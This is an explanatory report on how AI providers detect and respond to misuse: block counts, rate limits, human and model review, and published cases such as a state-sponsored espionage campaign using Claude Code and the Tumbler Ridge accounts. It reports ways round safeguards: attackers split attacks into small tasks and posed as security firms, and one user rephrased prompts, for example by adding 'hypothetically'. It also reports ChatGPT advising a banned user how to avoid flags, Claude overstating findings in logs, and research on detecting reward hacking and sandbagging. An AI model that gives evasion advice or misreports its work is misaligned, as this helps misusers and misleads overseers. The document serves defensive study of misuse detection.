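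The system reached an AUC of 0.96 using only IP addresses and browser details. The most suspicious 10% of logins included 89% of known account takeovers. If takeovers are rare, nearly all the logins in that group would still be honest, so blocking them all would be a mistake. Freeman and colleagues suggest allowing logins with low scores, blocking those with high scores, and asking for extra verification, for example through a phone number or email address, when the score is in between.

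Later studies found that such checks seldom inconvenience honest users. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021) examined a small service. Among the versions of the test that blocked just under 98% of targeted attackers, most never asked the typical user for extra verification. *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022), by Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, examined 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of a service belonging to the telecommunications company Telenor. Requests for verification were again rare, even when the system blocked more than 99% of attacks that used the victim's password and imitated some of the victim's usual circumstances. But the number of requests depended strongly on how often people logged in, since the system has little history to compare an occasional user's login with.

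Wiefling and colleagues also tried adding attack data, including the number of failed logins for each user, to the score. They concluded that services should use such data "with caution or not at all". Data on a user's normal behavior was more useful than the number of failed attempts to log in as that user.

An AI provider could use the same method to recognise a stolen account. If an account that normally writes marketing emails suddenly starts triggering malware blocks from a new country, the provider could reasonably ask the owner to confirm their identity. But the check establishes only who is using the account, so an owner who misuses their own account would pass.

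### Wrong passwords and blocked requests

A login system can identify a wrong password unambiguously by comparing it with the stored one, but a safety filter classifies a request by its meaning and may be wrong. For logins, the uncertainty is about who made the attempt. Herley and Schechter quote security researchers who see no reasonable way for a reviewer to tell whether a single login attempt came from a bot. A reviewer can read a blocked request and often tell whether it was harmful, so human review should be more useful for blocks than for failed logins.

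The value of a limit also depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. The table assumes independent attempts:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 3 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million, as with a random six-digit code | 0.0003% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 0.1%, as with a common password | 0.3% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10%, as with a filter that misses one harmful request in ten | 27% | 65% | Over 99.99% |

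A limit of 100 attempts protects a random code well but is useless with a filter that misses 10% of harmful requests, because even three attempts would give a misuser about a one-in-four chance of getting through. One success may be all they need, and the provider cannot take the answer back, whereas the owner of a stolen account can change the password. Limits are more useful when the filter is very accurate or the misuser needs many answers.

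Resetting the count after a success would be a serious mistake for AI accounts. A successful login is evidence that the person knows the password, but anyone can get a request past a filter by asking something harmless. Suppose a provider used the doubling delay above, with the one-hour cap, and a user needed 40 attempts to get a harmful answer. The 39 blocks would delay the user by about 28 hours. If every passed request reset the delay, the user could ask a harmless question after each block and wait only 39 seconds in total. The provider could instead let the delay shrink gradually, so that a security tester with occasional false blocks would seldom wait long.

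Herley and Schechter's method for estimating hostile traffic also depends on attackers rarely succeeding. Suppose 5% of honest logins fail and a site records 950,000 successes and 250,000 failures. Honest users would account for about 50,000 of the failures, so the other 200,000 probably came from attackers. The same subtraction applied to a safety filter's blocks would miss every harmful request that passed. It would also count honest security testers as attackers, because the method assumes that all groups of honest users fail at the same rate.

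Fingerprint and face recognition are a closer precedent, because they too can reject the right person. NIST calls biometric matching "probabilistic" and allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system can detect fakes such as photographs. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and it must disable the method after at most 50 failures, or 100 if it can detect fakes.

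NIST recommends that a biometric system wrongly reject the owner less than 5% of the time. But these false rejections can cluster, as a safety filter's false blocks do. For example, an owner with a wet finger may be rejected several times in a row.

When a fingerprint reader reaches its final limit on failed scans, the system offers another way to log in if the user has set one up. More scans would provide little new information if a wet finger caused the failures. Likewise, when an AI account reaches a limit on blocked requests, the provider could have somebody read the requests or ask the customer for proof of their profession.

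## What reported misuse cases looked like to the provider

Four misuse cases that became public in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what evidence providers had. They involve an espionage campaign, attempts to copy Claude, an explosion in Las Vegas and a school shooting in Canada. The published reports include no counts of safety filter blocks, so we can only infer whether a count would have helped from what the users asked and how the misuse came to light. The sanctions in these cases applied to accounts rather than to agents, which here means running programs.

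### Break-ins that looked like security tests

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

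The hackers chose the targets, and their software divided each attack into small technical jobs for separate Claude agents. One agent might list the services running on a network while another tested whether a stolen password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told Claude they worked for security firms testing clients' defences. Claude carried out 80–90% of the work. The hackers mainly approved the important steps, such as using stolen passwords or choosing which data to take.

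Legitimate penetration testers send the same kinds of requests, so a filter that checked each request separately would have had little evidence of misuse. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but it does not say which signals it used or mention any filter blocks.

Speed could have been one of those signals, since the campaign made several requests a second at its peak. If one account sent two a second, or 7,200 an hour, a filter with a 0.4% false-positive rate would block about 29 an hour even if all were harmless. A fixed limit of 20 blocks a month would have flagged the account within the hour, but any fixed limit would have flagged an equally busy honest company just as quickly.

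The range of targets was probably stronger evidence of misuse than the blocks. Few customers have a reason to probe the networks of thirty unrelated organisations in several countries. A large security firm might, but it would have its clients' permission, and the provider could ask for proof.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The notifications were needed because closing a Claude account does not end a break-in. In one attack Anthropic describes, Claude created a hidden user account in the victim's system so the hackers could return. The hackers also seem to have passed lasting access to other teams.

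In the logs, Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a major discovery. An investigator who accepted every reported success would have counted too many victims.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic does not allow competitors to distill Claude. Anthropic says DeepSeek collected more than 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million and MiniMax more than 13 million, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

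Many of the prompts asked for ordinary help with coding or data analysis. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and clear reasoning. A business could send the same prompt, and it contains nothing that a filter for dangerous content would block.

Counting blocks per account would almost certainly have missed these campaigns. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. At the 0.4% block rate assumed earlier for innocent users, an average account would have two or three blocks, and it would need eight to exceed the funnel limit.

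The accounts were easier to recognise as a group than individually. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced some of them to particular researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. Variations of the same prompt also arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. A monitor that groups similar requests, like the monitors in the experiments described earlier, could look for that repetition.

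Anthropic has since built classifiers to detect distillation, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 cover attempts to copy the model. Blocks for such attempts could now be useful evidence if the provider counts them across linked accounts. A single block might come from a student's experiment, but blocks on 300 accounts that share a few payment cards would be hard to explain innocently.

### Ordinary questions before the Las Vegas explosion

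On 1 January 2025, a US soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Las Vegas police said on 7 January that he had used ChatGPT while preparing. He had asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

Target shooters and people planning a fireworks display ask questions similar to the soldier's. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. A warning is not a block, so he may have triggered no blocks. The police investigation made the questions public after the explosion, and OpenAI said it was helping the police.

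A filter sensitive enough to flag such questions would run into the base-rate problem described earlier, because almost everyone it flagged would be harmless.

### The Tumbler Ridge accounts

In the Canadian case, OpenAI's systems did flag the user. According to police, on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

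O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. The account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit that Bond (2026) describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*.

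Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI employees debated whether to notify the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and the company banned the account.

In lawsuits, victims and their families dispute this account of the decision. They allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that the head of that team was involved or that public relations influenced the decision.

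The user also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public and then gave to the police. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises a Mother Jones investigation of both accounts from September. The user reportedly told ChatGPT about the ban, and its reply included the reason for the original flag and advice to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical to avoid another. ChatGPT sometimes refused the user's later requests, but the user got round refusals by repeating a prompt or changing it slightly, in one exchange just by adding the word "hypothetically".

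This account of the chats relies on one journalist. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article, by Mark Follman, does not describe its sources. Follman later told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter. OpenAI declined to answer his questions.

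A block count would have added little on the first account, because the automated flag had already brought the case to human reviewers. It might have helped on the second, where the user met repeated refusals with slightly changed prompts. A count can measure this kind of persistence, provided that OpenAI logs the model's own refusals as well as filter blocks. But a crime novelist might also respond to a refusal by explaining that the scene is fictional, so a reviewer would have needed to read the surrounding conversation to tell the difference.

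The user's description of the earlier ban was more specific evidence than any number of refusals. A classifier could send such statements to a reviewer to check whether the ban was real and what it was for. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its systems flagged the second account. If they did, the company apparently did not connect those flags with the person it had banned.

ChatGPT's reported advice also complicates the earlier case for explaining sanctions. Users can appeal a mistaken ban more effectively if they know the reason for it, but they do not need instructions for avoiding the next flag. A provider could have the model refer users who ask about bans to the official notice and the appeal form.

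### When to tell the police

Mistakenly referring a user to the police can bring officers to the home of somebody who was writing a story or describing a private fear, whereas a mistaken suspension takes away a service. But people can die if the provider fails to refer a case that the police needed to know about.

OpenAI's older threshold required planning that looked credible and imminent. According to O'Leary, the company has made its criteria more flexible because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the same account today.

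To illustrate what a broader threshold involves, suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and five belong to people who will go on to attack someone. These figures are invented.

| Rule for referral | Future attackers referred | Other people referred |
|---|---|---|
| The chat names a target, a means and a time | 1 | 10 |
| Reviewers see a serious risk, even with details missing | 4 | 200 |

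Under the broader rule, the provider refers three more attackers and 190 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 63 for each extra attacker. Whether this is acceptable depends largely on what the police do next. They may already know whether the person has guns or has threatened someone, and a quiet records check harms an innocent user much less than an armed visit. But a referral does not guarantee that the police will prevent an attack.

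Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, argues for requiring companies to report violent threats. He told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who profit from them. A legal duty would make it harder for a company to stay silent for its own benefit. But if the duty applied automatically above a set number of blocks, the police would receive reports about many historians, novelists and distressed people, and would still not hear about someone like the Las Vegas soldier. A duty to report what a trained reviewer judges to be a serious threat would avoid much of this, though it would still depend on the company's reviewers.

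OpenAI began revising its criteria several months before O'Leary's letter, but the letter does not mention re-examining accounts OpenAI had already banned. Whenever a provider broadens its criteria, it could review recent bans for violence. In the example, the older rule would have left the cases of four future attackers closed.

O'Leary also promised local support services for users in distress and direct contacts with Canadian police so that referrals reach them quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for failing to alert the police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

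### What suspension achieves without an investigation

A suspension immediately stops the account from getting more answers. This can be valuable when someone is close to getting dangerous instructions, because a provider that waits for a full investigation may act too late. But the effect lasts only until the person regains access some other way.

OpenAI suspended the first Tumbler Ridge account after a human review, but the practical result was the same as that of an automatic ban, because the company closed the account and informed nobody outside. OpenAI's existing system for recognising banned users who returned failed to find the second account. O'Leary promised to improve that system, give priority to the highest-risk offenders, and periodically review the thresholds for detecting possible violence.

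Suspension can leave a provider knowing less about a dangerous user. If the user opens a new account, its block count starts at zero and it lacks the old account's history of flags and human judgements. Unless the provider links the two accounts, a reviewer who sees one ambiguous request on the new one may reasonably let it go.

Anthropic says the companies that resold Claude to the distillers used networks of fraudulent accounts and routinely replaced each banned account with a new one. Bans can still make this business more expensive. The table uses invented prices for opening an account to show how much bans add to the cost of each exchange. The distiller pays this on top of any normal charges.

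| Exchanges before the ban | Added cost if an account costs $5 | Added cost if an account costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 670 | 0.75 cents | 7.5 cents |
| 100 | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| 10 | 50 cents | $5 |

Banning accounts sooner and making them harder to open both raise the cost per exchange. A distiller who needs millions of exchanges would notice an extra 50 cents on each, but a person who needs one answer about a weapon would not. Filter quality matters more than ban speed for stopping that person.

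Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. The same programmes can reduce false blocks for honest researchers, so stricter checks may delay people with good reason to apply.

An investigation can also reveal more if the provider leaves some accounts open for a while. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shift would have been harder to observe if Anthropic had already closed every account. Delay makes less sense when each answer could help somebody commit violence. The provider could then block the dangerous topic at once and keep the account's records for investigators, whether or not it later bans the account.

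### Accounts that stand for many people

Even a thorough investigation may identify the wrong person if the account holder has sold access to others. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attacks' lower cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

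An attacker can run an open model on their own computer without any provider's filters, so there are no blocks to count. The provider's filters still work on requests from a reseller's customers, but its records show the reseller's accounts instead of the people making the requests. In its remark, the NCSC did not say how many attackers use resellers.

Anthropic's February post describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. With this kind of resale, an account's block count combines blocks from different people, and one person's blocks may be spread across many accounts.

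Suppose a reseller has 1,000 customers who each send 500 requests a month, and it spreads each customer's requests evenly over 100 accounts. If all the customers are innocent and have a block rate of 0.4%, each account will average 20 blocks from its 5,000 monthly requests. Replacing one innocent customer with a hostile one whose block rate is 5% raises that average to only about 20.2, an increase far too small to notice.

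If the reseller instead keeps each customer on one account, ten people share each account. The account with the hostile customer would get about 43 blocks on average, which exceeds the funnel limit of about 33. The provider would probably notice it, but suspending it would also cut off nine people who had done nothing dangerous. Some of them may not know that the reseller lacked permission.

Asking the account holder for identification would not solve this, because the reseller could supply a real or stolen identity unrelated to the hostile customer. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are more useful for finding the reseller's other accounts. The provider can then close those accounts for unauthorised resale without proving that every user was hostile. It should not record the blocks as evidence against the person named on the account, because that person may be a victim of identity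 theft.

The end-user codes described earlier do not solve the problem either, because a reseller could send false ones to hide its customers. A provider should trust the codes more when they come from a company that has a verifiable business and has acted on earlier warnings.

### How cases become public

These cases are a poor sample of all misuse. Anthropic chose to publish the espionage and distillation cases, while the Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge cases drew attention because of the violence. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, nearly all without any public description of what happened. News outlets would rarely report that a block limit had stopped someone after ten crude requests for malware. The published cases may therefore make block counts look less useful than they are.

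Including other missing cases would make every method look worse. A provider cannot report misuse it never noticed, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see what a person does with another company's model, a limit Anthropic acknowledges.

The same selection affects trends. In a separate study of people misusing AI for cyber operations, Anthropic found that the share of them it rated medium- or high-risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, as Anthropic concludes, but better detection of serious cases could also have raised the share.

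Companies may have other reasons to publish a case. Anthropic cites the distillation campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported. This does not make its evidence false, but outsiders cannot check the metadata the accusations depend on. In the Tumbler Ridge case, both OpenAI and the people suing it have an interest in how the public understands the June 2025 decision.

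The first Tumbler Ridge account is also hard to assess in hindsight, because knowing about the shooting makes it look like an obvious warning. To judge how strong the warning was at the time, researchers would need to know how many other accounts received the same flag, how reviewers handled them and what their users later did.

Legal proceedings could provide some of this evidence. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report*, 2026). In October, The Canadian Press reported that OpenAI was contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents about the attack (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has also lost a bid to keep the shooter's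 chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). If the logs include the filter's verdicts, they could show whether the second account ever triggered a flag.

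## How well people review what filters flag

Providers usually turn to human review when a block count is ambiguous. Review helps only if reviewers can tell a hostile record from an innocent one, even after hundreds of cases. The closest evidence comes from related work done by nurses, security analysts, and software testers who approve an agent's commands. "Agent" here means the running program, while the reviewers mostly make decisions about accounts.

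### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

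The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of all commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

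Several things limit what a provider can learn from the study about reviewing accounts. The testers had none of their own work at stake. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It did not report how often testers refused harmless prompts, which matters a great deal when most flagged accounts are innocent. Testers also saw one command in the middle of other work, whereas an investigator knows that something has raised suspicion, has a history to read and can spend several minutes on it. An investigator should therefore do much better than 13.6%, though the decline over a session is a reason to worry about long queues.

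People may review a complete plan more carefully than one of many small permission requests. In real use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The gap is consistent with this idea, but it doesn't measure vigilance, since users may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session and found serious harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, counting only harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

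### Alarm fatigue in security teams and hospitals

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks, have a job much closer to reviewing flagged accounts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. If each alert took 15 minutes to review, an analyst there would work about 2,500 hours for each one linked to a real attack. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the breach of the retailer Target as an example of the danger, because security products had raised alerts before the company dealt with the attack.

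Researchers disagree about how much false alarms harm this work. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) examines analysts' views of the alarms they receive and concludes that more interpretable and meaningful alarms would reduce burnout and improve decisions. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with security staff and argues that false positives did not significantly affect the security operations centres studied. It also reports that managers and analysts disagreed about their centres' problems, so findings about false alarms may depend on whom researchers ask.

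*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of one security operations centre on real alarms from their own workplace, asking whether each alarm indicated a true security problem and why. They decided correctly in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification, even though they were experienced and knew the systems. The sample was small and came from a single centre, and the employees knew they were in a study.

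Hospital researchers have counted alarms for longer, and the false-alarm rates they report depend heavily on what counts as false. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which each patient set off 950 to 987 alarms a day, of which 70.8% were valid and 15.3% false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false-alarm rates of 86% to 99.5%. Part of this gap probably comes from valid alarms that need no response, such as one for a low oxygen reading that returns to normal within seconds. According to *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, only 5–13% of alarms lead to a clinical response, while responding to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time. A filter block on an honest penetration tester is similar to a valid alarm that needs no response.

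*Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* quotes a rule of thumb that people respond to about 90% of alarms from a system they think is 90% reliable, and to about 10% from one they think is 10% reliable. Suppose account reviewers behaved this way with a queue of 1,090 flagged accounts, of which 90, or about 8%, were hostile. They would look carefully at only about 90 accounts, and if they chose those at random, they would find about seven of the hostile ones. Real reviewers would do better than random, as nurses do when they consider the patient's condition and how long an alarm has lasted.

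Some people respond to frequent alarms by switching them off. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* lists inappropriate silencing among the consequences of alarm fatigue, and *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related patient deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. Similarly, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

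A provider can learn whether its reviewers are tiring by watching what they do. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues combined a questionnaire with video of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit (*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, 2017). A provider could similarly log the time reviewers spend on each account and mix in old cases whose correct answer it already knows. If a reviewer recognised 40 of 50 planted hostile accounts, their true detection rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%.

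### The cost of 1,090 reviews

In the example that opened the discussion of thresholds, the rule flagged 90 hostile accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 1,090 takes about 272 hours. That is about three hours for each hostile account, and nearly enough work for two full-time employees if the rule runs once a month.

Improving the rule saves far more time than hurrying the reviewers. The sequential test described earlier would flag the same 90 hostile accounts but only 100 innocent ones, which would cut the work to about 48 hours, or half an hour per hostile account. To finish as quickly under the first rule, reviewers would have to decide each case in under three minutes, which would make them more like the testers who clicked through prompts.

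The estimate of three hours per hostile account also assumes that reviewers never err. If they were right 83% of the time (the security analysts' figure) about both hostile and innocent accounts, they would confirm 75 of the 90 hostile accounts and wrongly confirm 170 of the 1,000 innocent ones. Precision would rise from 8% to 31%, so if the provider suspended every confirmed account, more than two-thirds of the suspensions would still be mistaken.

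The base-rate problem therefore applies to people as well as to filters. A provider could ask a second employee to review the 245 confirmed cases without seeing the first verdict, and suspend only if both agree. This would take another 61 hours, and the provider would suspend 62 hostile accounts and 29 innocent ones, a precision of 68%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a second reviewer reading the same record is likely to make the same mistakes.

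Review times also vary widely around an average of 15 minutes. A reviewer can close a case in a minute if all the blocks concern a novelist's murder scene, but an account that ran many agents for a week might take days to review.

### What belongs in a case file

Reviewers' accuracy depends a lot on the information they are given. An alert like those OpenAI sends about running agents is enough to find one suspicious item, but to judge an account, a reviewer also needs to know what surrounded the item and how unusual it was.

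Take the security tester from earlier, who had 15 blocks in 500 requests. The details below are invented.

| Part of the file | What it contains | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked items | Five tasks, each tried three times | There were five events, not fifteen |
| Surrounding requests | A draft report that names a client and the systems she may attack | She may have permission |
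| Denominator | 500 checked requests, and a usual block rate of 3% for security testers | Fifteen blocks is normal for this work |
| Account history | Two past reviews that found nothing harmful, and a filter update on the 9th | The recent rise may come from the filter |
| Innocent explanation | An authorised penetration test | Which facts would prove it wrong |

From the first row alone, she seems to have kept trying to get past the filter. Adding the denominator can be enough to change that verdict, and it is easy to include because the provider already has the number.

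An innocent explanation is useful only if it could be proved false. "She may be a professional" fits almost any account. "She is testing this client's systems with its permission" implies that every target belongs to the client, so it is wrong if the requests also probe three unrelated companies. The reviewer should check the explanation against something outside the conversation, such as a contact at the client, since the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign also told Claude that they worked for security firms.

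If an earlier reviewer cleared the account after two minutes, or confirmed a wrong flag, a new reviewer who sees that verdict may repeat the mistake. Recording what the earlier reviewer read would help, as would hiding the verdict until the new reviewer has formed a view.

Reviewers should also write down which items decided the case. The employees in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* were usually right without being able to justify their decisions properly. That may be good enough for closing an alarm, but a suspended customer needs a reason to answer in an appeal.

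### Letting a model sort the queue

A model can read every flagged record before any employee does, close the cases that look harmless and pass on the rest. Security teams already use such systems. *CORTEX* describes an earlier system that learned from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. The paper reports that systems of this type reduced workloads while missing few real threats.

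*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors the agents it runs inside the company. Four automated layers come before the human response, in this order: probes of the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. It has an easier task than a provider judging customers, because it can see what its staff asked their agents to do and can question them about it.

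Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well models do this kind of reading. They used records of agents working on test tasks, which human reviewers at the AI evaluation group METR had labelled for misbehaviour. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told the agents to sabotage their tasks and then deleted the instruction from the record.

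A model that screened the 1,090 flagged accounts with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would forward 72 hostile accounts and 50 innocent ones. The table compares this with the procedures above, again assuming reviewers are right 83% of the time and make mistakes independently.

| Procedure | Staff hours | Hostile accounts confirmed | Innocent accounts confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
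| One person reads every case | 272 | 75 | 170 | 31% |
| A second person checks the confirmed cases | 334 | 62 | 29 | 68% |
| A model sorts, then one person reads the rest | 31 | 60 | 9 | 88% |

Sorting cuts review work by almost nine-tenths and greatly reduces wrongful confirmations. It may also keep reviewers more alert, because 59% of the cases they see are now hostile. But it misses 15 more hostile accounts than one person reading everything would.

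These figures are probably too favourable to the model. The 1,000 innocent accounts are in the queue because they already look suspicious, so the model is likely to be wrong about more than 5% of them. At a 20% false-positive rate, it would send 200 innocent accounts to the reviewers, who would need 68 hours, and precision would fall to 64%. This is still much better than having reviewers read every account in the queue once.

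Hall and Thompson concluded that the models were very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not good enough where an overseer must catch nearly every case, because trying to catch more cases led to more false alarms. By the same reasoning, a provider could let a model choose which accounts staff should read first, but shouldn't let it close a case involving a possible mass-casualty weapon.

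A sorting model can also go wrong in ways that an error rate doesn't show. METR relied heavily on AI to investigate a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and the analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. A sorting model might accept a hostile user's cover story in the same way, so a case file should include the original requests alongside any summary.

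Hall and Thompson tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both declined to label the records. A provider needs a rule for such refusals, and should send the records to a person instead of counting the refusal as evidence against the user.

The provider also has to review some of the cases the model closed, because otherwise it would never learn what the model misses. In the example, the model closed 968 cases, 18 of which were hostile. Reviewing a random 100 would take 25 hours, nearly doubling the staff time, and would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one hostile case.

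### Who may read the conversations

If employees read all 1,090 flagged records, they read the conversations of 1,000 innocent people, or 11 for every hostile one. Some of those conversations will be about illnesses, sexuality or confidential work, because these subjects set off filters. Having a model sort the records first cuts the number of innocent people whose conversations an employee reads to 50, which both saves labour and protects privacy.

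Microsoft restricts how both AI models and employees review flagged material on its Azure service. The model that checks flagged prompts and answers uses them only to confirm the first finding and inform the decision. The monitoring system doesn't store what the model reads during this check or use it for training. Employees can open flagged material only from secured workstations, after a team manager has approved each request. For services that customers run in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

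These rules limit who reads a conversation, but not how much of it they read. A good case file increases the exposure, because the surrounding requests and the account's history reveal far more than the blocks do. A provider can reduce this exposure by opening the file in stages. The tester's 15 blocked requests are 3% of what she sent that month. If the reviewer can decide the case from those requests and her monthly total, nobody needs to read the rest. If not, the reviewer can ask for the requests around each block, and only then for older history.

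A reviewer who stops early may miss evidence that clears someone, because it is often in the surrounding requests. Reviewers should be able to close a case after reading only the blocked items, but should have to read further before recommending a suspension.

Microsoft has approved some Azure customers to opt out of having its employees read their prompts. It still notifies these customers of possible abuse and advises them to be ready to respond to avoid an interruption, so in effect the customer has to investigate. A hospital could have its own privacy officer read the flagged requests and report what caused them, which may work better than review by an outsider who doesn't know the hospital. This arrangement fails if the customer itself misuses the service, so the provider has to check customers carefully before granting the exemption.

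Customers' privacy choices also affect what a provider can learn about its own mistakes. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions covered only accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. Law firms and clinics are probably less likely to agree than hobbyists, so error rates from this sample may not hold for customers with the most confidential work.
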